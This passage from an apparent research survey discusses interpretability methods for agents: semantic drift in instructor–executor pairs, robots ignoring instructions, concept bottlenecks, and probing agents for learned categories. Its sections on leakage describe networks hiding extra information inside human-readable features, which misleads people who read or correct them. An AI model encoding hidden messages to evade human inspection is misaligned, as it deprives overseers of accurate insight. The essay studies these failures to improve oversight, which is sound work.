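| Imitation-trained | Original | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| From variant D | D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| From variant E | E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| From variant F | F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The first row is the most informative, because the imitation-trained instructor had kept the human meanings. Part of the gap in that row, 48.4% against 60.7%, comes from extra practice, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that training on several games reduces drift. The executor trained on three games played as many games under each set of rules as the other executor played in total, which gave it three times the practice. When the other executor also got three times the practice, its win rate was only 1.5 points lower.

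The executor trained on three games also played better than the one trained on one game when each was paired with its own instructor. It lost 15.8 points when switched to the imitation-trained instructor, while the executor trained on one game lost 17.3. Some of that loss must come from the instructor's weaker strategy, because imitation alone had produced much worse play. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of changed meanings from differences in skill.

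Jacob and colleagues' other test measures meaning more directly. They gave the executors random instructions to build a particular unit and recorded which unit was being trained whenever an executor began training one. For each instruction, the probabilities of the different units add up to 1. They added up the probabilities of the wrong units across all the instructions, so an executor that always followed instructions would score 0. The executor trained on one game scored 2.98, and the one trained on three scored 1.98. If the totals cover all seven types of unit, the executors trained a wrong unit about 43% and 28% of the time, respectively.

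So drift falls by a third but doesn't disappear. The paper gives no total for the executor before reinforcement learning, when it may already have made some of these mistakes. The measure also can't distinguish an executor that has redefined a word from one that now ignores it and builds whatever suits the situation.

The most revealing error in MiniRTS is that the executor builds spearmen when the instruction says "swordman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so pairs that misread the order this way win more often, and reinforcement learning makes the misreading more common. Here the drift arises because the reward favours the wrong meaning, whereas in the two-button game the private code was no better than English and the starting values determined which one was learned. A second task removes this pressure only if it changes which unit is worth building.

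The messages still clearly affected play. The executor trained on three games won 88.3% of games under variant D with the instructor trained for those rules, 41% with an instructor from a different variant and 33.2% with a random one. Although the executor could always see the whole visible part of the map, it probably had to use the messages because it worked with three instructors whose rules called for different armies, and the map didn't show which rules were in force.

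Another approach uses an instructor that doesn't train on the game. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose sub-goals for several agents in MiniRTS and in a cooperative cooking game. The language model works from a written description of the game, and the agents learn in advance to carry out sub-goals in English, with a reward for each one they complete. Since the language model's weights never change, it can't develop a private code with the agents. It can still choose bad sub-goals, so the system prompts it to reconsider when one fails.

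This reverses Armstrong's arrangement, because the instructor knows the game only in words and the executors observe it directly. It's a sensible way to keep the language readable, but it doesn't produce the kind of network he wanted to study, which has to turn a screen into human categories to play.

### Robots that take orders from another model

The same division of labour has become common in robotics. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence in which one model sends commands to another. The high-level model receives camera images and a person's request, such as one for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, and produces a short command like "pick up one piece of lettuce". The low-level model uses this command, the images and the robot's joint positions to produce movements. The high-level model chooses a new command every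 second, or as soon as the person says something.

The two models start from the same pretrained network and then train separately. The researchers recorded operators steering the robots by remote control, divided the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds, and labelled each skill. The low-level model learns to reproduce the movements that go with a label. The high-level model learns to produce the label from the images and a request, which another AI model invented to fit the label. Shi and colleagues report that the pair followed people's intentions better than a single model that handled everything.

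Semantic drift like that in MiniRTS is unlikely here, because no shared reward trains the two models together. The commands also contain information the low-level model can't get from its cameras, since only the high-level model receives the person's request. But the low-level model also receives the images, so it may still act on those alone.

Recent experiments suggest that models of this kind often ignore a changed instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies that had learned to pick up a particular object in each scene. They left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. The other three policies tested in simulation went for the requested object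 in less than 2% of trials. On real robots, π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials.

The instruction had reached the network. Jiang and colleagues trained probes on the activations for the instruction's words, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both of the policies they examined. The robots could also pick things up, as they usually completed the original task. They failed at using the instruction to choose the object.

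The words do have an effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, every policy succeeded less often at the original task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that, in tasks with several goals, altered instructions made a robot carry out other behaviours from its training, even when these didn't match the instruction. Here the instruction selects from a set of familiar movements, somewhat like the single code for each instruction in MiniRTS. Such an executor responds to messages but wouldn't interpret a new combination of features correctly.

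### When the scene gives the task away

*APT* (2026) and, before it, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) give a short mathematical argument for why training allows a robot to ignore its instructions. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the movement in a human demonstration. H(ℓ | v) is the entropy of the instruction given the scene, a measure of how uncertain someone would be about the instruction after seeing only the scene. The benefit of listening is the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the movement:

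I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

This quantity is symmetric in the instruction and the movement, so it also equals the amount by which the movement reduces uncertainty about the instruction, H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a). Entropy can't be negative, so reading the instruction can reduce the lowest loss a policy can reach by at most H(ℓ | v).

If 99 of every 100 demonstrations in a scene have the same instruction, H(ℓ | v) is about 0.08 bits, and a robot that ignores the instruction loses almost nothing in training. With four equally common instructions, it is 2 bits, so using the instruction may help much more. The bound limits how much a policy can lose by ignoring the instruction. It doesn't show that training will produce such a policy, but both papers point out that a policy without language is simpler and expect training to favour it for that reason. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026)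 calls the result a vision shortcut.

An experiment in *LangForce* (2026) shows that a robot may perform almost as well without instructions. A model that never received any succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them.

This argument counts against combining the loose version of Armstrong's instruction route with a strong simplicity penalty. If the executor sees everything the instructor sees, and the instructor always sends the same message for the same screen, H(m | o) is zero and the message gives the executor no new information. The message may still save the executor some work, since the instructor has already analysed the screen. But a penalty on the executor's weights applies to every connection that reads the message, so if the executor can use a cue on the screen that incurs a smaller penalty, it is encouraged to ignore the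 message. In the strict version, the executor can't see the screen and has to rely on the message.

Jiang and colleagues' results with random sentences fit the argument well, because the policy π0.5 had learned to rely on language far more where the scene didn't reveal the task. The researchers used four task sets from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In LIBERO-Object, each scene goes with a single task. Given a random sentence as its instruction, π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of attempts, down from 98.2%. In LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

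### Changing the instruction halfway through

A robot may not follow a new instruction partway through a task, even when the old and new tasks share a scene. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) let a robot begin one LIBERO-Goal task and then gave it the instruction for another. They repeated this from many points in each task and averaged the success rates to get a steerability score. Three leading policies each completed more than 90% of the tasks when the instruction stayed the same, but their steerability scores were only 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, with π0.5 the highest.

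To find out why, Chen and colleagues trained a probe to identify the task using only those visual activations of the policy that did not depend on the instruction. It identified the correct one of ten LIBERO-Object tasks with 95.8% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The policy could therefore identify the task from the images, which helps explain why it might ignore the instruction.

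This was a small test, with about 100 evaluation samples, and high accuracy isn't surprising when each task has its own scene. It also shows only that the information was available to the policy. In a second experiment, more relevant to switching, Chen and colleagues compared two runs that began in the same scene with different instructions. The probe couldn't distinguish the runs before the robot had grasped anything, but it could afterwards, because the images now showed what the robot had picked up. So the robot needs the instruction to start the task, but by the middle it can continue from what it sees. In ordinary training data the instruction never changes partway through, so the robot doesn't learn to check it again.

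ReSteer therefore adds training examples of switching between tasks. It takes a moment in the middle of one task, generates a movement that leads from there into another task, and labels it with the second task's instruction. The robot then has examples in which the correct movement from the same view depends on the instruction. This is close to the idea behind Jacob and colleagues' two opposite tasks, and it raises H(ℓ | v) at the points where it had been low. To choose those points, ReSteer estimates how much the instruction affects the policy's movements in each situation. Switching can't work where this estimate is low, and it may still fail where the estimate is high, because a new instruction may change the movement without making it correct.

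In simulation, ReSteer raised steerability by about ten percentage points. On a real robot in a kitchen scene, switching succeeded in 7% of attempts with the original π0.5, 33% after ordinary training on the kitchen tasks and 73% with ReSteer. Success on single tasks fell slightly, from 90% to 85%. The exact switching rates are uncertain, because the detailed results for five kinds of switch average 24%, 40% and 84% instead, and appear to come from about five attempts each. Both sets of figures rank the three models in the same order.

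Producing examples of this kind takes a lot of work, because the number of possible switches grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks allow 90 switches, and each can happen at many different moments. For a game, it might be easier to hide part of the screen from the executor, for instance by letting it see its own ship but not the enemies. The executor could then steer accurately without being able to work out the number of enemy ships.

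## Making every decision pass through named concepts

The instructor and the executor can also be two halves of one network. The first half turns the screen into values for the named features, and the second half chooses a move using only those values. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck and call the named features concepts. It resembles the strict version of Armstrong's instruction route, but passes a fixed row of numbers instead of messages.

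Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it its usual form:

decision = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as the pixels on the screen. The function g turns it into k numbers, one for each named feature, and f turns those numbers into a decision. To build such a model from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k units and train each unit to match the labels for its feature.

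The two-circuit spaceship agent can't exist in this design, because a dodging circuit couldn't bypass the named layer. Unlike a question head's answer, the count feeds into the choice of move, but changing it may still have no effect if f gives it no weight. The design guarantees only that whatever affects the move passes through the named layer.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods:

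- **Independent training.** g learns from the labels, and f learns from the true feature values. The two halves are first connected when training is over.
- **Sequential training.** g learns from the labels first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- **Joint training.** Both halves learn together by minimising decision loss + λ × answering loss, so a wrong decision also changes g.

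They tested these on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with no named features and one with the equivalent of a question head:

| Network | Typical error in X-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
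|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Question head | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck made predictions less accurate on the birds but not on the X-rays, where the features are the ones radiologists use to assign the grade. On the birds, the question head gave the best result, and joint training recovered much of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues attribute this recovery to the fact that joint training can modify the features to suit the decision.

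That freedom has a drawback when features are corrected by hand. Replacing two predicted features with their true values reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, but in a joint model with a small λ, replacing predictions with true values made the grades slightly worse. The second half of that model evidently relied on something in the predictions other than the features.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

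The most detailed test of bottlenecks in game-playing agents comes from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose a move in three stages:

1. **Objects.** The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen with their properties, including type, current and previous position, size and colour.
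2. **Relations.** Functions that people wrote in advance calculate relations from this list, such as the speed of the ball or its vertical distance from the player's paddle.
3. **Actions.** A small network learns from the reward to choose moves based on these values. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move.

A person can therefore read why the agent made a move. In one state of a skiing game, for example, the last question on the path to "right" was whether the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

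Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary deep agents that learned from pixels on nine Atari games. They also trained guided SCoBots, for which a person removed features that seemed unnecessary. In Skiing and Kangaroo, the guidance also included extra rewards.

| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Deep agents | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
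| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Without guidance, SCoBots matched or beat the deep agents in every game but Freeway, where they were slightly behind. But the comparison favored SCoBots, because their object lists came from a tool that reads the console's memory, so they never had to find anything on the screen. The deep agents were also weaker than they could have been. Deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo instead of 790 on an older version of the games with a standard adjustment to the rewards. The results show that an agent can play well from named features, but not that training can produce those features from pixels, which Armstrong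 wanted to study.

The most useful result from Delfosse and colleagues is a fault they found in an agent trained to play Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree of an unguided agent showed that it positioned its paddle by the height of the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the enemy's paddle the more reliable cue.

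To check this, they made the enemy's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both SCoBots and deep agents fell to the level of random play. Nobody had noticed the problem in the deep agents, although Pong is one of the most studied games in the field. Maps of which pixels influenced those agents had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

Deleting the enemy from the list of objects fixed the problem in SCoBots. Agents without it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the enemy was invisible. Nobody can repair a deep agent this way, because its network has no entry for the enemy. The feature's label was accurate and the agent did use the feature, but it should not have relied on it. People could see and correct this fault because the decision had to pass through a list they could read.

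### How many labels an agent needs

An agent that learns its features from pixels needs labels, and reinforcement learning involves millions of screens. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, developed a method for using far fewer. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps a random selection of the screens, so that they aren't all near-copies of one another.
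2. Five networks predict the features of each screen. If three of them agree on the most common answer and two don't, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
3. The method requests labels for the screens with the most disagreement.
4. The first half of the agent trains on the labels. Its weights are then frozen while the second half trains on the reward.

Labeling has to be repeated during training because a skilled agent encounters different screens from a beginner. In a version of Cartpole played from pixels, using all the labels in a single round cut the reward to 53% of the maximum.

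Ye and colleagues compared LICORICE with an earlier method that could use as many labels as it liked:

| Environment | Named features | Screens labelled | Reward | Error in features | Labels used by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole from pixels | 4 | 500 | 100% | 0.02 (mean squared error) | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 99% | 5% | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 99% | 0% | 1 million |
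| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 15 million |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 10 million |

DoorKey and DynamicObstacles are small grid worlds. Each label covers every feature on a screen, so the 5,000 labels in Pong contain 35,000 separate values. One person could feasibly provide them, though it would be a lot of work. In the experiments, the labels came from the games' code or memory, so these figures don't account for the mistakes human annotators would make. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, supplied the labels, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in the grid worlds but less than 25% in the other three environments. A newer model might do better.

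The reward column doesn't measure how much reward is lost by having a bottleneck, because 100% is the score of an agent that received the true feature values. A high score is also little evidence that the features are right. In Pong, a simpler method that labelled the first 5,000 screens it encountered earned 98% of the maximum reward with 54% of its feature values wrong, though many of those errors may have been near misses, since each feature has between 88 and 704 possible values and only the exact one counted as correct.

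### When the list leaves something out

Like the executor that can't see the screen, f receives only the named features as input. If the only feature is the number of ships, the agent can't learn to dodge, however long it trains. Adding the direction of the nearest ship solves this, but a person has to come up with that feature.

Making every decision pass through named concepts is harder in games where the relevant facts aren't properties of objects. Delfosse and colleagues point out that an agent in Ms. Pac-Man has to find its way through a maze, which their lists don't describe. People guiding an agent can also remove information it needs. In Boxing, guided SCoBots scored 69.0, against 97.1 for unguided ones. The person guiding them had removed the previous positions, speeds and velocities, leaving the agents with no direct information about movement. This may well explain the lower score,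 though Delfosse and colleagues don't discuss it.

One way to avoid leaving things out is to let training choose the concepts. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go agent whose bottleneck did not measurably reduce its performance. The agent won every game against GnuGo, a free Go program, but its concepts have numbers instead of names. When the researchers substituted random moves wherever concept C16 was active, which was in 15.4% of positions, the win rate fell to 51.8%. Doing the same for C47, which was active in 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. These tests show which positions require good moves, but not what C16 means to a Go player.

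### A message hidden between 0.62 and 0.67

An incomplete list of features may not lower the network's score, because the network can pass the missing information through the listed features. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose the spaceship agent has a single named feature, the probability that an object ahead is an enemy. Some objects are blurs, which turn out to be enemies 64.5% of the time and harmless debris otherwise. A blur is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent should steer away from it. If g gives 0.645 for every blur, f can do no better than chance at choosing which way to steer. But if g gives 0.62 for a blur on the left and 0.67 for one on the right, f can steer right when the number is below 0.645 and left when it's above, so the agent never hits a blur.

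A person reading the named layer would correctly take both numbers to mean "probably an enemy". The hidden message raises the average answering loss only from about 0.651 to 0.652, but it cuts the playing loss from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero (both losses are cross-entropies). Joint training would therefore favour the message unless λ were above about 500, and even then the network could use two numbers closer together. A simplicity penalty would give some protection, because f needs large weights to react to a tiny difference.

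The message also ruins interventions. Suppose a person recognises a blur on the left as an enemy and corrects 0.62 to 1. Since 1 is above 0.645, f steers left, into the enemy.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the right decision y that the predicted values ĉ add to the true values c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

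H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for ignored instructions. If we know only whether the blur is an enemy, we still have one bit of uncertainty about which way to steer. The predicted value removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

### How researchers found leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) returned to the knee X-rays and gave each model only one of the ten features. A predictor that received the true value of that feature had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the feature. The jointly trained bottleneck's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. The unit meant to report one clinical sign evidently carried most of the information the model needed to predict the grade. Models with independent or sequential training did about as well as the predictor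 given the true value, so Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that these methods do not reward g for encoding the decision.

Named concepts can leak extra information even when training gives no incentive for it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential bottleneck to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts: whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and the model should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability of "four" depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not four", and some digits look more like a four than others. The part of the model that predicts odd or even from the concepts learned to use these differences.

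Even meaningless features can carry information in this way. Mahinpei and colleagues split the images at random, used each image's side of the split as a feature, and again predicted whether the digit was odd or even. With 100 such features, accuracy was 92.4% using the predicted probabilities and 78.3% using the true yes-or-no values.

Another experiment tested an incomplete list of concepts. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had named features for only two of them. Someone who knew only those two signs would be certain when they matched and have to guess when they differed, for an accuracy of 75%. Jointly trained bottlenecks exceeded 90%. If a game-playing agent were trained this way, its score would not show that the list was too short.

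There is some evidence of leakage in agents too. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained bottleneck agents to cook together in a simple game, then replaced their predicted features with the true ones. Performance fell very slightly, although more accurate information should have helped or made no difference. The drop may have been small because the named features already covered most of what the task required.

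*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of why this matters. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using features such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of those features, so the model may encode it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change what the model assumes about the spread.

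### Rounding, bypasses and leakage scores

The simplest remedy is to round each feature before f receives it, so that 0.62 and 0.67 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data where the features revealed nothing about the answer. The model was highly accurate when it used probabilities, which could only be due to leakage. Rounding them reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected from guessing. The spaceship agent would also go back to guessing, which would show that its list of features is incomplete but wouldn't supply the missing ones.

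Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a compromise in which the model draws yes-or-no values at random using the probabilities and averages the resulting decisions. For the two blurs, the chance of steering right could then differ by at most five percentage points, too little to be much use as a message. Neither rounding nor sampling stops a jointly trained network from giving a plainly false "yes" when that improves its play enough, just as an instructor can send "four" as a code for dropping the bomb.

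Another idea is to add an unnamed unit to carry whatever the list omits. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their three-number task, the extra unit did not reliably learn the missing feature, and the named units still carried information about it. A wider bypass, which also gives f an unrestricted description of the input, can restore performance. But according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), such models can become much less accurate when f has to rely on the bottleneck alone. The bypass also removes the guarantee that every decision passes through named concepts, which makes the two-circuit agent possible again.

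Ordinary training only requires each unit to predict its own feature, so the unit can also encode other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) addresses this directly by adding a loss term that penalises each unit for information unrelated to its feature. This term has to be balanced against the rest of the loss, and if the list of features is incomplete, an effective penalty must reduce performance somewhat.

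Researchers have also tried to measure leakage so that they can detect it. Parisini and colleagues propose two scores. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted feature carries about the decision, compared with its true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted features carry about one another. They report that these scores are good predictors of how a model responds when people correct its features. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both for four kinds of model:

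| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model, with a list of numbers for each feature | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These results come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The energy-based model in the last row has a leakage score of almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its named features. A low leakage score therefore counts in a model's favour only if the decision depends on the named layer.

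The scores are also estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to compute it, and they tested it mainly on artificial data. All these measures require true labels, so they can't be used to check a feature on unlabelled screens.

For a small game agent, the safest design seems to be the one LICORICE uses for features with a fixed set of values. The first half learns only from labels, and its weights are frozen while the policy trains, so the playing loss can't change what the named features mean. Because f receives only the most likely value of each feature, extra information can't be hidden in decimals. A question head offers neither protection, although its answers may be just as accurate. Even with LICORICE's design, the labels fix the features' meaning only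 on the kinds of screen that people labelled, and the agent can't use any fact about the game that they left off the list.

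## Training the agent to predict, and finding its categories afterwards

The methods so far all start from a list of features that people wrote before training. Under the third position, people train the agent only to predict, without such a list, and look for familiar categories afterwards. The first argument for leaving out the list is that an agent can answer questions about the current screen correctly without having a model of the game.

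### Counting ships and predicting them

A reader of *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these* objected to Armstrong's example question about the number of ships on the screen. The reader thought that a model is fundamentally about predicting the future, and that a network that counts ships may be only a pattern recogniser. A question head can answer its question without predicting anything.

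Prediction requires more information than Volodin's crude Cartpole policy, which uses only the direction in which the pole leans. If a push of 10 newtons lasts 0.02 seconds, a 1-kilogram cart gains 0.2 metres per second and a 2-kilogram cart gains 0.1 (ignoring the pole), so the two carts need different predictions even if the same policy suits both. But a network has to represent the mass to predict well only if the mass varies. If every cart in training weighs 1 kilogram, the network can store the 0.2 in its weights, and no activation has to stand for mass.

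The reader who objected to counting also suggested that researchers could detect a model by finding the node that tracks the number of ships, then searching for another node whose activity predicts the first node's future activity. The reader thought a match would be strong evidence that the network simulates the future. However, counts change slowly, so a node that only copies the current count can appear to predict the next one. If the number of ships changes once a second and the game runs at 60 frames a second, the copy matches the next frame's count about 98% of the time. A fair test would concentrate on the frames where the count changes.

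The same reader proposed a way to force a network to build a model, by dividing it in two. The recognising half would train without extra constraints, and the modelling half would have to predict the recognising half's future activations. With r for those activations, a for the agent's move and m for the modelling half's output, the extra loss could be

prediction loss = Σ (m(r now, a) − r next)²

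Armstrong called the idea interesting and said he might use it. The prediction loss should not change the recognising half, because the easiest way to make activations predictable is to keep them constant, which is Volodin's problem of the closed eyes. If the loss leaves that half unchanged, it learns only from playing the game, so the model predicts only what the agent learned to recognise in order to play.

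Another reader had suggested MuZero as a better subject. MuZero has a part labelled "model", but the label only identifies where the model is. Volodin agreed that MuZero has something like a mental model but added that it isn't very interpretable, so most of the work of reading it would remain.

### Questions for an agent that learned only to predict

The most direct test of the third position predates Armstrong's post. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) put an agent in an L-shaped room containing objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours. The agent saw the room through a small first-person image. It earned a point for reaching each object, and could earn the points again once it had visited them all. Its memory was a recurrent network.

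Some agents had an extra network that started from this memory, received the agent's next moves and simulated what the agent would see. Das and colleagues compared two ways of training this network: a contrastive loss, which required it to tell the true future view from views in other episodes, and a loss called SimCore, which required it to predict the pixels of the future view.

A question decoder then started from the agent's memory at the end of a 30-second episode and answered questions like "What shape is the red object?" in one word. Its gradients stopped at the memory, so a wrong answer changed the decoder but never the agent. For comparison, Das and colleagues also trained an agent whose memory did receive these gradients, as in Armstrong's question-answering route, and a decoder that saw the questions but not the room:

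| Question | Question only | No prediction | Contrastive | SimCore | Trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object | 4% | 4% | 6% | 72% | 96% |
| Colour of an object | 10% | 10% | 8% | 81% | 81% |
| Whether a shape is present | 63% | 54% | 64% | 72% | 60% |
| Number of objects of one colour | 24% | 38% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| Number of objects of one shape | 24% | 34% | 39% | 39% | 45% |
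| Colour of the object near another | 9% | 9% | 10% | 59% | 72% |
| Shape of the object near another | 4% | 4% | 6% | 30% | 41% |
| All types | 29% | 31% | 32% | 60% | 63% |

Predicting pixels made the agent's memory almost as informative as training it on the questions did. The agent without a predictive loss also learned to visit the objects, but the decoder could not recover their shapes from that agent's memory, no matter how many layers the decoder had. This is good evidence that prediction can teach a network categories that it does not learn from reward alone.

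But the kind of prediction mattered. The contrastive agent explored as well as the SimCore agent, yet it answered questions hardly better than the agent that predicted nothing. A plausible reason is that the room contains different objects in other episodes, so the agent may need to remember only one or two details to pick out the true future.

The results are least encouraging for counting the objects of one kind, which was Armstrong's example. SimCore reached 39%, no better than the contrastive agent. An agent must remember where things are to predict its next view, but it never needs to know how many there are. The task was also hard because the agent could not see the whole room at once, and even the agent trained on the questions reached only 45%.

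To check that the decoder wasn't relying on memorised pairs, Das and colleagues left some combinations, such as a blue table, out of its training questions, while keeping other blue objects and other tables. The decoder still answered well above chance on the missing combinations, though less accurately than on the familiar ones. The ranking of the agents was also the same in a second simulated room. But the decoder needed correct answers to learn from, so the third position still requires labels, although they don't shape the agent.

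### A game board inside a move predictor

The best-known example of an untaught category comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The transformer received only lists of moves, such as "A4", with no description of the board or the rules, and had to predict the next move.

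The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer misclassified 1.7% at the best point in the trained network, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

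Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. If the network relied on this internal board, its predictions should become the legal moves of the altered position. They did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes for the same altered positions. The intervention also worked for positions that no legal game can reach.

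The linear probes failed because of the categories the researchers had chosen. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same trained network and found that it represents the board linearly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes give different results if the labels swap the two colours according to whose turn it is, which in effect changes the categories from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours".

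A little algebra shows why this matters. Let owner be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let turn be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = owner × turn

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add but can't multiply, so if the network stores the owner and the turn separately, the probe can read the owner but not the colour. "Mine" and "yours" are perfectly good human categories, but they weren't the ones people first looked for.

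### Plans and object detectors in agents trained on reward

Familiar categories can also form in an agent that trains only on reward, if the game requires them. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with no part designed to predict anything.

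The researchers guessed that the agent might plan in terms of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which a box will next leave it, if ever. Both depend on future moves, so nobody can label them until the level is over. Linear probes predicted both facts from the 32 activations at each square far more accurately than similar probes did from the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

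To find out whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe scores each direction by multiplying the activations g by a list of weights w and adding up the results. Adding w to the activations changes the score to

w · (g + w) = w · g + |w|²

which always raises it. In specially built levels, they used this to mark a short route as never used and a longer one as the plan. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the longer route in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with about 30% when they added random lists of weights. Rerouting a box was harder and worked in 56% to 81% of attempts.

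This limits how far Volodin's prediction about agents without models extends. A pole-balancing agent can simply react to the pole's lean, but a Sokoban agent that only reacts will soon push a box into a corner. The search was also easier than usual because Bush and colleagues already had the right concepts in mind, and the network's layers had the same grid shape as the board, so they knew which activations to read for each square. They leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

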